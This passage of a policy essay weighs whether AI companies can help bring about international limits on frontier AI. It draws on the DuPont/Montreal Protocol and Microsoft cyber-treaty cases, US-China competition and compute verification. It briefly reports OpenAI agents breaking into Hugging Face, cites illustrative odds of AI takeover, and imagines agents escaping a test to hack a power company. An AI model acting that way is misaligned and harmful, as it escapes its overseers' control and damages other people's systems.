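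Bringing about international rules can be very slow. Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and exporters complained that they were losing contracts to foreign competitors who could still pay bribes. The main industrial countries did not sign a convention against such bribes until 1997.

AI developers have had little reason to push for international rules. California's and New York's laws cost them so little that Chinese rivals gain almost no advantage from being exempt. SB 27, California's proposed cap on research, would burden American developers much more and give them a financial reason to want the same cap in China. But a company that loses business because of a strict law at home can also lobby to repeal it, which is usually easier than getting a treaty adopted. And a Chinese developer that sells mainly in China can ignore American demands.

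A leading developer can also press for international rules by refusing to sell its models to customers who do not meet a safety standard. Companies that rent out computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, can do the same with their chips. In the 1950s the US government used nuclear technology this way, offering other countries reactors and fuel if they accepted inspections. How much a seller can demand depends on the buyer's alternatives. If a model is worth $100 to a foreign customer and the best freely available substitute is worth $90, the customer will accept a standard that costs $5 to meet but not one that costs $15. Open-weight models provide such substitutes, so they considerably reduce what a seller can demand.

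Anthropic has already restricted access on other grounds. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever they operate, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing on the company's behalf. A Chinese-owned customer cannot regain access by becoming safer, so the ban gives it no reason to adopt a standard. Governments can also make such decisions for a company. Two Anthropic models went offline in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

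A company can also build the tools that would let governments check a deal. For example, it could develop and give away a method for inspectors to confirm how much computing power a training run used without seeing the model's weights. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for developing such technology faster so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements. But a Chinese inspector has good reason to distrust software from an American company, since it might contain a back door. Both sides would need to be able to take the tool apart, and preferably they would design it together. Even a trusted tool would check only the data centres that governments had declared.

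Finally, governments can adopt a company's conditional commitment. Fudan University analyzed the conditional pause that Anthropic described in June 2026 and concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part. Treaties can also be conditional. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was to take effect only once at least eleven members representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the countries that host most of the world's frontier computing power. By making a conditional commitment, a company would tell its government that the industry will not fight the treaty at home, but it cannot make the government sign. Requiring both the United States and China to take part would also give each a veto.

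### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is also the best-known example of a leading company helping to bring about a treaty that restricted its own product. The company was DuPont, which sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as Freon for use in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes in detail what the company did.

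In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

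DuPont's customers began giving up CFCs before the government required it. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans, other companies followed, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and its domestic competitors lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, so they could not raise prices.

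When the EPA proposed restricting other uses of CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan. The pressure for new rules then eased because the Reagan administration disliked regulation and new scientific reports lowered the expected loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), but it stopped because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal.

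In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a systematic review and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Montague, 1986), published in an environmental newsletter that December, put the company's share of world CFC production at 20 to 25 percent.

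DuPont persuaded the companies that bought CFCs to change their position, and waited for their alliance to announce the change before announcing its own. Through a trade association, it had already helped to develop a reliable system for reporting production. It also urged other producers to follow. European companies suspected that DuPont had secretly perfected a substitute, and would accept only limits that left some room for growth.

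Formal negotiations began in December 1986. Records published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, show that the Reagan cabinet was badly divided. The State Department and the EPA wanted strong cuts, while the Interior Department and others questioned the science. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would exceed the costs by about 100 to 1. On 24 June Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the EPA had supported. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production in about a decade.

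DuPont supported the treaty, though it had wanted a slower transition and did not yet accept a complete ban. On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its promise from the 1970s, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company sold $600 million of CFCs a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, and that its statement set no date for stopping.

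Governments then tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont's own explanation, which Glas gives in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, is that its position evolved with the best available scientific information. The timing in March 1988 supports this, since managers accepted the phase-out within a week of the panel's report. But the 1986 review used models and assumptions much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, so the company could have reached its conclusion earlier. And when DuPont first backed international limits, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole.

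The threat of American regulation had also grown. Steed and the director of the industry alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The State Department expected that, without a treaty, the courts would make the EPA restrict CFCs in the United States alone. DuPont had already lost business to Europe that way in the 1970s. Its support for the treaty depended partly on American officials making sure that European producers gained no advantage, as Vogel would predict. In 1987, the year of the treaty, DuPont told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*.

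Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The main CFCs had become cheap commodities that earned little. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. It hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the old price, 40 percent of the volume would bring in twice the revenue. But nobody would pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

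People often add that DuPont already had the substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont patented a way to make HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this claim by comparing the number of patents that mentioned any of 14 substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number wasn't growing. Dugoua estimates that the treaty raised it by 400 percent, or by 135 percent using a more cautious method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding a breakthrough would probably have filed a burst of applications as soon as the treaty was signed.

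These findings are compatible. Chemists knew which molecules might work, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment. DuPont bet that it would do this better than its rivals.

Falkner warns against explaining the CFC case entirely as a scheme for profit. The producers had fought regulation for more than ten years, had to spend heavily on substitutes and lost a profitable niche. Some customers then did without those substitutes. Electronics companies, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company could afford to give them up.

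The threat of regulation best explains why DuPont acted in 1986. It knew of possible substitutes in 1980 but still fought the EPA, so the hope of profit alone was not enough. The ozone hole made a domestic crackdown likely, and the substitutes made a treaty more attractive than continued resistance. For AI, this suggests that governments should not wait for a company to volunteer. A credible threat of strict national rules may make a leading company want international ones.

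DuPont's help also had a drawback. Governments relied on chemical companies to tell them which cuts were feasible, and DuPont used that position to defend HCFCs, substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. In 1992 American producers and their customers won permission to keep using HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030. But Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, which shows that a government can accept a company's support for a rule without letting it keep all the gains.

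### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft tried to start a treaty without any of DuPont's advantages. On 14 February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from cyberattacks by governments in peacetime. He modelled it on the 1949 convention that protects civilians in war (Vanian, 2017). In April Smith (2017) named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as one precedent, and in November he took the proposal to the United Nations.

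By April 2018 he had proposed six commitments for governments, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2018). Governments would not attack technology companies, private businesses or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the companies that could fix them. They would also show restraint in developing cyberweapons, avoid spreading them, limit offensive operations and help companies respond to attacks.

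Governments did not take this up. Instead, more than 30 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord that month, promising to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack civilians or businesses. The World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018) notes that the accord followed WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive attacks in 2017. In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call, a non-binding statement of principles that many governments and companies signed, though the United States did not join until 2021. The UN adopted a cybercrime treaty in 2024, but it deals with criminals and police cooperation, not attacks by states, so the treaty Smith wanted still does not exist.

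The most important difference is whom the rules would have bound. DuPont asked governments to restrict chemical companies, including itself, whereas Microsoft asked governments to give up weapons they wanted and could use in secret. Microsoft had nothing to offer in exchange, and it could not show through its own good conduct that a government would be safe without those weapons.

### Is AI more like CFCs or cyberweapons?

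| | CFCs | Cyberattacks by states | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available in time, at 5 to 10 times the price | None that governments accepted | Older or narrower models, but nothing equally capable and known to be safe |
| Producers | Fewer than six major ones | Many governments | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Ease of checking | Fairly easy, with large plants and reported output | Very hard, since attackers hide | Mixed, since chips are easier to count than research ideas |
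| Military value | Low | High | High |

Frontier AI is most like CFCs in having few producers. In an interview with Jordan Schneider in early 2025, Amodei said three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. Chinese developers have become stronger since, but there are still few enough companies for their governments to supervise them all.

The lack of substitutes is a much bigger problem. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. A company that was unusually good at making models safe could still profit from a strict safety standard, much as DuPont hoped to profit from its research. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that stand to profit from regulation "the green and the greedy".

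A leading developer might profit from a shared slowdown. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month until a competitor releases a better one. If that happens after six months, the developer's profit is $200 million. If a common rule delays it to nine months, the profit is $800 million. This gives developers a selfish reason to support a treaty, but it also leads critics to suspect them of wanting a cartel.

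AI is closer to Microsoft's case because it has military value. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. By agreeing to international rules, governments that depend on frontier models for such work would restrict themselves as well as the companies. A treaty would probably have a better chance if it began with dangers that no government wants, such as AI that escapes human control.

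AI companies also have less time than DuPont had. DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs twelve years after the first warning about them. In July 2026 Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was plausible within two years.

### What AI companies have proposed

OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a body like the IAEA included much of what companies later called pacing. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year, with the new body backing the agreement. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use could help enforce the limit, and that companies could voluntarily adopt some of the body's likely requirements in advance. They did not say what annual limit OpenAI would accept.

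Anthropic has put more emphasis on keeping the United States ahead. Chhabra called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China could catch up. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it. Amodei makes a similar argument in his June 2026 policy essay. The Decoder described the essay's idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

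That is hard to combine with the conditional pause that Anthropic proposed the same month, which would need China's cooperation. A large lead could give American negotiators something to trade and make a temporary slowdown less risky for the United States. But Chinese officials may see little point in a deal that keeps their country in second place. If Anthropic wants to use chip controls as leverage, it should say which verified limits would justify relaxing them. Otherwise China has no reason to think that accepting limits would end the controls.

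### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

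The letter had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported on it, and 1,224 a day later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter was therefore partly a corporate statement as well as an appeal from staff.

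Support varied across companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI division. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival developers for their talk of "doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed.

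Critics raised familiar objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies' leaders that "they could just stop". An OpenAI employee who signed as viemccoy partly answered these objections by saying that the letter asked the government for something the developers could not do on their own. That is true of a treaty with China, but much less true of the tools for verification. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could pay for research on verification and publish it without slowing down, and antitrust law would do little to prevent this.

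Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter played down the danger. He singled out its opening remark that a better future was "not guaranteed", and wrote that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. Mowshowitz agreed in part but defended the letter's vagueness, because it let people sign despite disagreeing about the size of the risk or the right time to slow down.

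The letter is a weaker step than DuPont's in 1986. DuPont supported capping production at its existing level, which gave governments a starting point for negotiations. The employees asked for the means to set a limit later. Their request could still be useful, since nobody can enforce a limit on AI research without some way to measure it. But unless somebody sets a date for the tools to be ready, the request could also become an excuse for delay, as DuPont's call for two or three more years of research did in the 1970s.

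The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, responded by suggesting that the US government use its existing talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. It also suggested that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification.

### Tying market access to compliance

A treaty needs some way to deal with countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with those countries in CFCs and products containing them, with the threat of a ban on products made using CFCs as well. Dugoua argues that this made the agreement economically binding, because a country could not profit by staying out and selling to the treaty's members.

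Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar arrangement for AI. Some of them worked at Microsoft. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each country passes its own laws to meet the standards and enforces them on its own companies.
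3. The organisation checks whether the country's rules and enforcement are good enough, and certifies the country if they are. It does not certify companies or individual models.
4. Member countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the approach follows that of the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping. Certifying countries lets the organisation use far fewer inspectors, and governments do not have to let foreigners regulate their companies directly. Similarly, if American aviation officials find that another country supervises its airlines inadequately, those airlines cannot start new services to the United States.

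Suppose a country would gain $20 billion a year by leaving its AI developers unregulated. It also sells the scheme's members $60 billion of goods a year that depend on AI, at a 10 percent profit. If the members banned those imports, the country would lose only $6 billion, so it would stay out. If more countries joined and its affected sales reached $250 billion, the ban would cost it $25 billion and it would be better off joining. The scheme therefore depends on a few large economies starting it together. The United States and the EU would be an obvious pair to start it, but neither could easily do it alone.

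Tracing AI through supply chains would be the hardest part. Inspecting a shirt wouldn't reveal whether an uncertified model had designed it or planned its delivery. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem, and decided in 1993 that banning imports of products made with CFCs but no longer containing them was not feasible. An AI scheme could start with products that are easier to trace, such as access to models over the internet and software with a model built in. It would still miss military AI, which a government can develop for its own use without exporting anything.

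A leading developer could help by recording which models go into its products and asking its business customers to do the same. It would also have a commercial reason to support the scheme, because the import ban would stop competitors in uncertified countries from undercutting it in its largest markets. But its home country would also have to be certified, and the United States would probably fail because it has no federal law on frontier models.

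## Would governments, including China's, follow?

International rules on AI would achieve little without China, the only country besides the United States with well-funded developers near the frontier. Amodei therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. A company that wants international rules has to work within that limit or help bring China into an agreement.

### How far ahead is the United States?

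Anthropic's *2028* put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026, but added that such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch combines each model's results on many tests into one score, then looks up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. If a Chinese model released in December matches an American model from the previous May, the gap is seven months.

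This method has weaknesses. It compares only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. Developers can also train a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. And the same gap in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If American progress doubles in speed, a Chinese company that stays seven months behind will be twice as far behind in ability.

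Estimates of computing power show a much wider gap between the United States and China than their models do. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. These figures are better evidence of how the American lead may change than of how long it is now. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have kept their models close to American ones through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation of American models, though as their competitor it has an interest in that explanation.

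If the lead is seven months, the proposed 60 to 90 day waiting period fits within it, since the AI Futures Project expects the waiting period to gain five months at most. The proposed 15 percent cap on research computing might gain a year, which is longer than the lead.

Catching up could take Chinese companies longer than the current lead, though, because they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Suppose American companies stopped completely and Chinese progress fell by a quarter as a result. Chinese companies would then need a little over nine months to close a seven-month gap. If their progress fell by half, they would need 14 months.

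### Stay ahead, stop first or keep going

Anthropic wants to extend the lead. It argues that if the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation, democracies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It fears that an authoritarian government with the best models could automate surveillance and repression, which have always depended on many people being willing to carry them out. It also says China's armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

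Anthropic also argues that a close race between two countries makes AI less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to pass rules that might hold their own companies back. It says a long lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead.

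The weak point of this plan is its timing. Anthropic expects AI that transforms society to exist by 2028, the same year it hopes to have the large lead. American negotiators would reach their strongest position just as the danger arrived, and would still have to agree on terms and set up inspections.

The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are not just a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The group therefore recommends a different order of events:

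1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The terms could follow Plan A, which the group wrote itself, or Plan S, a stricter draft treaty.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing, and tries to slow China down. This is Plan B.

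Plan S shows what a strict treaty might contain. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (about a thousandth of what leading models use), monitor those above 10²², and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Plan S accepts that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets.

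The disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and that the right choices can make it very small. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which racing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and careful American regulation that still keeps ahead of China lowers this to about 40 percent. They chose these numbers for illustration and say they are highly uncertain. The United States can make AI acceptably safe without a deal if a year of work is enough, but not if the real risks are close to those in the example.

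A serious risk of pausing before negotiations is that the United States could use up its whole lead during the talks and end up with no agreement. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol followed years of scientific work and informal discussion and still took nine months, about as long as the American lead would last in the example where Chinese progress fell by a quarter. A shorter pause with a published end date would show seriousness while giving up less of the lead.

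Amodei rejects a pause by one country. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries took part, but doubted it would last. He preferred national regulations, chip controls and limits on distillation.

President Trump does not want governments to slow AI. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. He said the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, his name for AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that American developers had to keep their lead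 as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Sacks would let individual companies hold back, but he opposes both a government approval process and a joint slowdown.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side. The case for this position is that Chinese hacking is a known danger, while AI that escapes human control is still largely a forecast, and a country that slows down because of a forecast may regret it. But a lead over China does not protect against American models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and they would have done the same damage if China had been ten years behind.

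Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and minerals also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

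### Do dominance and agreement undermine each other?

China's government will compare any deal with what it expects from racing. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a deal to slow down together at 40 if the United States complies, and at 0 if the United States secretly races ahead while China holds back. The table shows how sure China would have to be of American compliance to prefer the deal.

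| Situation | China's chances if it races (win, lose, catastrophe) | Value of racing | Trust needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is far behind | 10%, 60%, 30% | 22 | 55% |
| China is close behind | 40%, 30%, 30% | 46 | No amount is enough |
| China is far behind, and the deal is worth only 25 because chip controls stay | 10%, 60%, 30% | 22 | 88% |
| China is far behind and fears catastrophe much more | 5%, 25%, 70% | 10 | 25% |

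The invented numbers support one part of Anthropic's argument, which is that a government that expects to lose has more reason to negotiate than one that has nearly caught up. But they also show a drawback of treating chip controls as permanent. If the deal would keep China in second place with no prospect of better chips, it is worth little more to China than losing the race.

A deal requires the least trust when China itself fears an AI catastrophe. American developers can influence that fear directly by giving Chinese scientists good evidence of failures in American models. Publishing an account of a safety test that a model failed may do more to bring about a treaty than extending the American lead by another year, provided the account does not also help readers build a stronger model.

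A longer US lead makes China readier to talk, but it may also make the United States less willing to accept limits, since it would have more to give up. Trump has said he was reluctant to agree to new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China may also respond to pressure by spending more on its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will keep working for some time, but the longer they last, the more reason China has to become independent. Once it succeeds, the United States will have lost its strongest leverage without getting anything in return.

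The Institute for Progress's policy recommendations, which Noahpinion published, include both extending the American lead to gain time and leverage and developing the technology to verify an agreement. These policies are compatible if the government decides in advance what it would exchange the lead for, but they conflict if staying ahead is itself the goal, because then no agreement that limits the United States would be good enough.

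Amodei's plan also puts an alliance of democracies before talks with China. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group will struggle with verification and legitimacy. A biological weapon designed with AI's help would threaten people whichever side their government is on, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have little reason to let inspectors in. The objection is right that the rules must eventually include countries outside the alliance, but a smaller group can test them first. The members would have to keep the rules open to change when China joined, since it is unlikely to accept a finished text.

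### What a treaty would have to verify

Neither government would take the other's word that it was limiting AI. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a country has, whether it is hiding any, what they are used for, and whether researchers are breaking the rules in some other way.

Counting chips is the easiest part of verification. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start with sales and production records, then visit data centres to check serial numbers against them. Smuggled chips and older stock would leave gaps in the records. China's growing domestic chip industry would also have to open its factories to inspectors.

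How hard it is to find hidden data centres depends heavily on the limit set on training compute. A training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 700 million hours on an H100. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 320,000 chips, which would draw roughly 450 megawatts with their servers and cooling. That is nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and satellites and power records would reveal it. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same three months needs only about 320 chips, drawing about 450 kilowatts, which a large office building could hide.

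Stricter limits are therefore much harder to enforce from a distance, and Plan S has to track even small numbers of chips. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the plan's threshold of 16 chips makes sense.

**Checking what the chips do** requires access to the data centre. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method in 2023 that could reveal an illegal training run without making the developer publish its model. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun short parts of that training on a trusted computer to confirm that the record matches the fingerprints.

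Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 1 percent of them, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from the run. If the run used a tenth of a percent, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. This method depends on an accurate count of chips, because sampling declared chips cannot catch a run on undeclared ones.

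**Monitoring research** is the hardest part. A better training method may fit in a short file, and an engineer can memorize it. If new methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The treaty would therefore have to lower its limit on training over time or restrict research as well. Inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers, but a determined government could still hide a small team.

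The waiting period that Amodei proposes would be difficult to verify internationally. Inspectors would need to see computer logs inside the company, because the rule limits which model researchers use for a particular kind of work, and counting chips would not show that. To verify a cap on research computing, they would have to confirm that chips said to be serving customers were doing so. For this, Lifland and colleagues suggest giving auditors extensive internal access and having developers promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

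METR's evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of the access that an international inspector would need, so these companies can find out what an inspector would see and which secrets are hard to protect. They could test inspection methods at one data centre and publish how often those methods missed a deliberate violation. A Chinese developer could repeat the test in China without giving Americans access to its facilities.

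### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at talks in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), experts say the two countries might cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both are vulnerable, but that mistrust would limit this cooperation.

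Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That night, the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the two sides had agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

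The two governments described their agreement in slightly different terms. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American version with the Chinese one, which still refers to an AI dialogue and an AI channel. The difference matters only if one side later claims that an incident was not serious enough to count as super intelligence.

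A channel like this can prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. Suppose an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning, with technical details that helped them shut the agents down, would give them a reason to believe it was an accident.

It can do this only if the sender knows about the incident and is willing to admit it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The US side also depends on developers, who will usually notice an escape before any official does, and no federal law requires them to report it. A company could fix much of this problem by promising to inform the US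 government within hours whenever one of its models enters a foreign system.

The companies' influence on the agreement is hard to establish. The American proposal came eight days after Amodei's first essay, and Amodei welcomed the channel in November. But governments have used crisis lines since the Cold War and would not have needed an AI company to suggest one. Setting up a channel also puts neither country at a disadvantage in the race, which helps to explain why they agreed so quickly.

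Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing models before release. Three days before Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Analysts told CNA that these curbs would test the improved relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

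The meeting went ahead and produced one more agreement. Bessent said that both presidents wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be very hard to verify, because a human who approves every recommendation in two seconds would still count as involved. It also doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

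New chip controls therefore did not stop China from talking. But China has so far agreed only to things that require little sacrifice, so the autumn's talks are weak evidence that it would accept real limits while the controls remain. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's proposals and its companies' promises

China's government speaks much more favorably of global rules than Trump does. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A Chinese safety framework published that September lists loss of human control as a risk. After the Washington summit, China's government called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’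 for advancing AI*, 2026). Xi again called in Shenzhen for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

China risks little by making these appeals while it is in second place. A common limit would restrain American companies first, and might let Chinese ones catch up before it affected them. China's proposals also emphasise access to the technology for poorer countries and contain little about capping capabilities. The United States could test how serious Beijing is by offering a verified limit that would bind both countries at once, but Trump refuses to discuss limits, so China does not have to respond to such an offer.

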